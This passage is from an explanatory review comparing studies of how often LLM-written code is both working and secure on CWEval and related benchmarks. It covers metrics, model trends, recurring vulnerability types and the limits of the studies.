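| func-sec@10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
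| Gap at *k* = 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The values for ten attempts are rounded. In task A, for instance, the chance that none of ten programs is secure is about 0.0006. Of the 160 working programs, 110 are insecure, so the conditional vulnerability rate is 110/160 = 0.6875. This rate doesn't depend on *k*.

The gap between how often a model's code works and how often it is both working and secure can mislead on its own, because it also depends on how often the code works. A weak model that solves 20% of its tasks, always insecurely, has a gap of 20 percentage points. A stronger model that produces working code for 90% of tasks and secure working code for 60% has a wider gap of 30 points, although only a third of its working code is insecure.

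Reported improvements can also be confusing because there are two ways to express them. If a method raises the joint pass rate from 20% to 25%, the gain is five percentage points, or 25% of the original score. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports changes as percentages of the original score, which gives larger numbers, while most figures in earlier sections are differences in percentage points.

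### One attempt or many

A score for one attempt estimates how often a developer who accepts the first answer gets a secure solution. A score for 10 or 50 attempts estimates whether the model can write a secure solution at all. In the example, allowing 10 attempts solves the problem in task A but makes no difference in task B, where the model never writes a secure program.

More attempts help only if somebody can tell which program is secure. A developer with good security tests could generate ten programs for task A and keep one that passes. Without such tests, the developer would see about eight working programs, on average three of them insecure, and have no obvious reason to prefer one. For users who don't think about security, the relevant score is therefore func-sec@1, while func-sec@50 is a better indication of what models might produce with better prompts or training.

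The number of programs per task also matters. Evaluators usually draw many more programs than *k*, so that the formula averages over many possible selections. Cannavale and colleagues drew ten programs per task and reported the score for *k* = 10. There is only one way to choose ten programs from ten, so each task scores either 0 or 1, and one program that succeeds by chance can change a task's score from 0 to 1.

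### The first CWEval scores

Peng and colleagues published the first CWEval scores in January 2025, for models from 2024. These are the results in percent for the larger models they tested, with 100 programs per task:

| Model | func@1 | func-sec@1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 46.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0 | 38.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.3 | 36.2 | 33.1 |

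The gaps are similar, although the models differ by more than ten points in how often their code works. More attempts helped, but GPT-4o's func-sec@50 was 70.7%, so about 29% of the time, 50 attempts produced no solution that both worked and was secure.

Larger models were mostly better at security, even where they had no advantage in functionality. With 50 attempts, GPT-4o mini was slightly more likely than GPT-4o to produce working code (95.8% against 93.5%) but less likely to produce code that was also secure (67.7% against 70.7%).

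### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

In their October 2026 study, Santos de Moura and colleagues examined whether newer models do better by testing three successive versions of each of seven model families. Two families, from Google and OpenAI, are proprietary. The other five, Alibaba's Qwen and those from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, have *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download and run the models. Where a family also offered a smaller, cheaper model alongside its flagship, they usually tested that too, for a total of 32 models.

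Every model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800. The prompts did not mention security. For the four oldest Google and OpenAI models, the researchers reused Peng and colleagues' programs, partly because Google no longer offers Gemini 1.5. They also raised the limit on answer length from 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) to as many as 65,536. Newer models often reason at length before answering, and the old limit could have cut them off before they wrote any code.

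In every family, the newest flagship had a higher func-sec@1 than the first, but none closed the gap. With one attempt, the gap for the newest flagships ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change in the gap from the first flagship to the newest, in percentage points. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Months apart | Change, 1 attempt | Change, 50 attempts |
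|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | 5 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −3.7 | Not significant |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

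The table doesn't show which family progressed fastest, because the periods differ so much. OpenAI's starts with a non-reasoning model from May 2024, while MiniMax's starts with a reasoning model from December 2025. Reasoning can't explain all of the progress, since the DeepSeek models ran without it and still narrowed the gap.

Google's result shows why the gap should be read alongside the other scores. Gemini's func@1 rose from 69% to 94%, and its func-sec@1 rose by about as much, the largest func-sec@1 gain of any family, so the gap barely moved. But the insecure share of working programs, which is the gap divided by func@1, fell from about 45% to about 30%. Someone who uses Gemini's working code is therefore clearly better off than before.

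Progress was also uneven from one version to the next. OpenAI's middle version, GPT-5, had a gap of about 10 points, slightly smaller than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released eleven months later. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap with 50 attempts widened significantly at the middle version, while the gap with one attempt hardly changed. Santos de Moura and colleagues infer that these middle versions stopped producing any secure solution for some tasks, although their average program stayed about as secure as before. The gap narrowed again at the next version in all three families, so comparing only the first and newest models would have missed the temporary widening.

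### Whether smaller models are less secure

Many developers choose the smaller model of a family because it costs less. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between a small model and the flagship of the same generation, half with one attempt and half with 50. Nine differences were statistically significant, and in eight of them the small model had the wider gap. Chance alone would make about one of the 22 significant, so small models probably do tend to have a wider gap.

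DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working code nearly as often as the larger V4 Pro, but less of its code is secure, a difference that a developer who only checked whether the code worked would miss. GLM 4.7 Flash is worse than GLM 4.7 at both functionality and security, so the gap between its two scores is about the same.

Gemini 3.7 Flash is the exception among the nine. Its gap with one attempt is narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it produces secure working code about as often. It also came out six months later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

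### Weaknesses that persist and weaknesses that return

The averages don't show the large differences between weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues computed the conditional vulnerability rate for each weakness and examined the 16 with the highest rates. Many of these rates fell over time. The rate for server-side request forgery fell most consistently and was lower at the end than at the beginning in every family.

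Two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), remained close to the maximum almost everywhere. Response splitting works in a similar way to log injection. A web server's reply starts with headers, one per line. If the program copies outside input into a header without removing line breaks, an attacker can add more headers or replace the page that follows. The insecure programs often checked carefully that the header was of the right type, but then assigned its value unchanged.

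Removing line breaks is a single step, and the models can evidently do it, since more than half of GPT-5's working programs were secure against response splitting. GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. Models also seem able to prevent log injection but don't do so unprompted, since Claude Opus 4.7 prevented it once Farinha supplied written requirements.

Results for other weaknesses differ between model families. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that makes the browser run commands hidden in it. None of the working programs from OpenAI's newest flagship had this weakness, while the share of insecure programs from Qwen's models remained at the maximum. For path traversal, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved strongly, but at least half of the working programs from each of the other newest models were insecure.

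Some newer models also made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided:

- The newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse on uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400). Earlier models searched a text for the exact words supplied. The newer ones treated those words as a *regular expression*, a small pattern language, and an attacker can write a pattern that takes extremely long to match.
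- Gemini 3.1 Pro again wrote code that runs a user's text as a program, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped doing.
- GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model in the study, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses.

The first of these shows how a more skilled model can write less secure code. A search that supports patterns is more useful than one that only finds exact words, but a neutral specification contains no warning about the security risk of supporting them.

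Results also varied by programming language, with C having the highest conditional vulnerability rate in 27 of the 32 models. The largest difference between languages was in programs that check a digitally signed token, such as one that proves a user has logged in. A careless program accepts whichever signing algorithm the token specifies. This weakness (CWE-347) appeared in 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of those in C, but in only 4% of those in Python. The models' Python code was safer here because the Python library refuses to read a token unless the programmer names the algorithm. The unsafe YAML loader that CWEval's Python prompt imports had the opposite effect.

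### Where the earlier study disagrees

Cannavale and colleagues ran CWEval on 12 models, four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama. They concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer, with proprietary models narrowing the gap only marginally and open-weight models stagnating.

With ten attempts, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2 (the newest GPT model tested), 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. As in the later study, no model family closed the gap, and log injection and response splitting stayed near the maximum throughout. The OpenAI results were also close to the later study's. With one attempt, the gap fell from 36 points for GPT-4 Turbo to 14 for GPT-5.2, while in the later study it fell from about 30 for GPT-4o to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

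The first disagreement is about whether models have become safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues say they have, because func-sec@1 rose in every family. Cannavale and colleagues emphasise the gap between functionality and security, which narrows only if security improves faster. They call the narrowing "marginal", based on an estimated difference of about 5 points between GPT-4 Turbo and the next version, GPT-4o. But in their own figures, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude over all four versions. "Marginal" fits Llama, whose gap showed no significant change, much better than it fits GPT.

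The two studies also disagree about open-weight models. All five open-weight families in the later study narrowed the gap significantly with one attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, kept a gap of 28 points, close to the 29.6 of Llama 4 Scout. The simplest explanation is that Llama, the only open-weight family in the earlier study, was not typical. The earlier study may also understate Llama's progress. Its first three Llama models had 70 billion parameters, but the researchers' computers could not run the largest version of Llama 4, so they used the smaller Scout as the last model. The later study, which is broader, is therefore the better guide here, though it doesn't show that open-weight models are generally as secure as proprietary ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol still had the narrowest gap.

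Cannavale and colleagues found similar trends in all five programming languages when they averaged over all weaknesses. The later study found large differences between languages for individual weaknesses. The two results are compatible because averaging over weaknesses can hide such differences.

Both studies also report that newer proprietary models did worse on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory. In the earlier study, the conditional vulnerability rate rose from under 10% for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to the newer models writing more ambitious low-level code that contains subtle memory errors. That is possible, but they don't test other explanations. Their rates for individual weaknesses also call for some caution, because the text gives 18% for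 GPT-5.2 on path traversal while the chart shows zero.

### What the scores can bear

Several of CWEval's 31 weaknesses have only one or two tasks, so Santos de Moura and colleagues describe their results for single weaknesses as observations about those tasks. The results for server-side request forgery support this caution. They improved in every family on CWEval, but the six agents tested on LSCBench almost never avoided the weakness.

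Drawing 100 programs per task gives a precise estimate of how a model handles these 119 tasks, but doesn't measure how it would handle others. The tasks also cover fewer than 119 distinct situations, because Peng and colleagues translated many of them from one programming language into others. A model that misunderstands a scenario in Go may well misunderstand it in C. The statistical tests in the later study treat the 119 tasks as independent, so they probably make the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

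Another worry is *contamination*, where a model has seen the test during training. CWEval has been public since January 2025, including its secure reference solutions, so newer models may have learned from them. Cannavale and colleagues argue that this would strengthen their main finding, since the models still write insecure code even though they may have seen the answers. This is a good argument about the failures, and it applies equally to log injection and the regressions in the later study. It doesn't support the improvements, because contamination would also raise scores. This problem is greatest for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, whose first flagships came out before CWEval and whose newest ones came out after it. In the other four families, even the first flagship came out after CWEval, so contamination could have affected both ends of the comparison.

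Testing models on new tasks is the obvious way to avoid contamination. When von Arx and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BaxBench, 81% of its programs worked and 60% both worked and were secure. On tasks from their 40 newly generated scenarios, 83% worked but only 36% both worked and were secure. Contamination might explain some of the drop, but if the model had memorised BaxBench, one would also expect fewer of its programs to work on the new tasks. BaxBench's creators also never released reference solutions that a model could memorise. A likelier cause is that the generated attacks are more thorough than those written by BaxBench's experts, as the comparison on identical programs showed.

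The new scenarios have three levels of difficulty, based on how many kinds of request the program must handle. Claude's joint pass rate was 36% on the easy ones, 40% on the medium ones and 25% on the hard ones, while its functional pass rate stayed between 81% and 84%. Harder tasks can therefore reveal more insecure code without making the programs fail functional tests more often.

CWEval also tests single functions, and scores from such short exercises may not apply to whole projects. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap, for example, was 13 points on CWEval and 64 points in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, although neither set of prompts mentioned security. LSCBench's tasks are much longer, and some depend on rules that the description omits. The size of the gap depends as much on the tasks as on the model, so neither figure is the model's true gap.

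Finally, both CWEval studies may understate the gap, as Cannavale and colleagues point out, because the tests don't include every possible attack.

### Newer models and other rankings

New models come out faster than these studies do. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and by October Kadam listed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the current models. None of these is in the CWEval studies or in LSCBench's results. Extending the trend to them would be risky because a single new version often brought back old mistakes.

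Companies that sell security tools publish rankings more often. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* covers 21 combinations of model and agent software on real-world tasks. In results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 in the agent software Cursor had a functional score of 84.9% and a security score of 24.0%, the highest of all. The same model in OpenAI's Codex software scored 62.6% and 22.4%. Changing the software moved the functional score by 22 points and the security score by less than two. On SecRepoBench, agent software also helped GPT-5 mostly with functionality.

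Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is more pessimistic about progress than the CWEval studies. GPT-5.5 led its summer 2026 results with a security pass rate of 68%, and six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. The average across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested over four years is 56%, which the company says hasn't changed. This score covers security alone, so it can't be compared with a joint pass rate. The average over a changing set of models can also stay flat while each model family improves, for example if newer sets include more small models.

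Some published scores have no comparison. LLM Stats' *SecCodeBench*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, which ranks first with 68.3% for code that is both functional and secure. The same model is the newest Qwen flagship in the CWEval study, where it wrote no working program that was safe from cross-site scripting.
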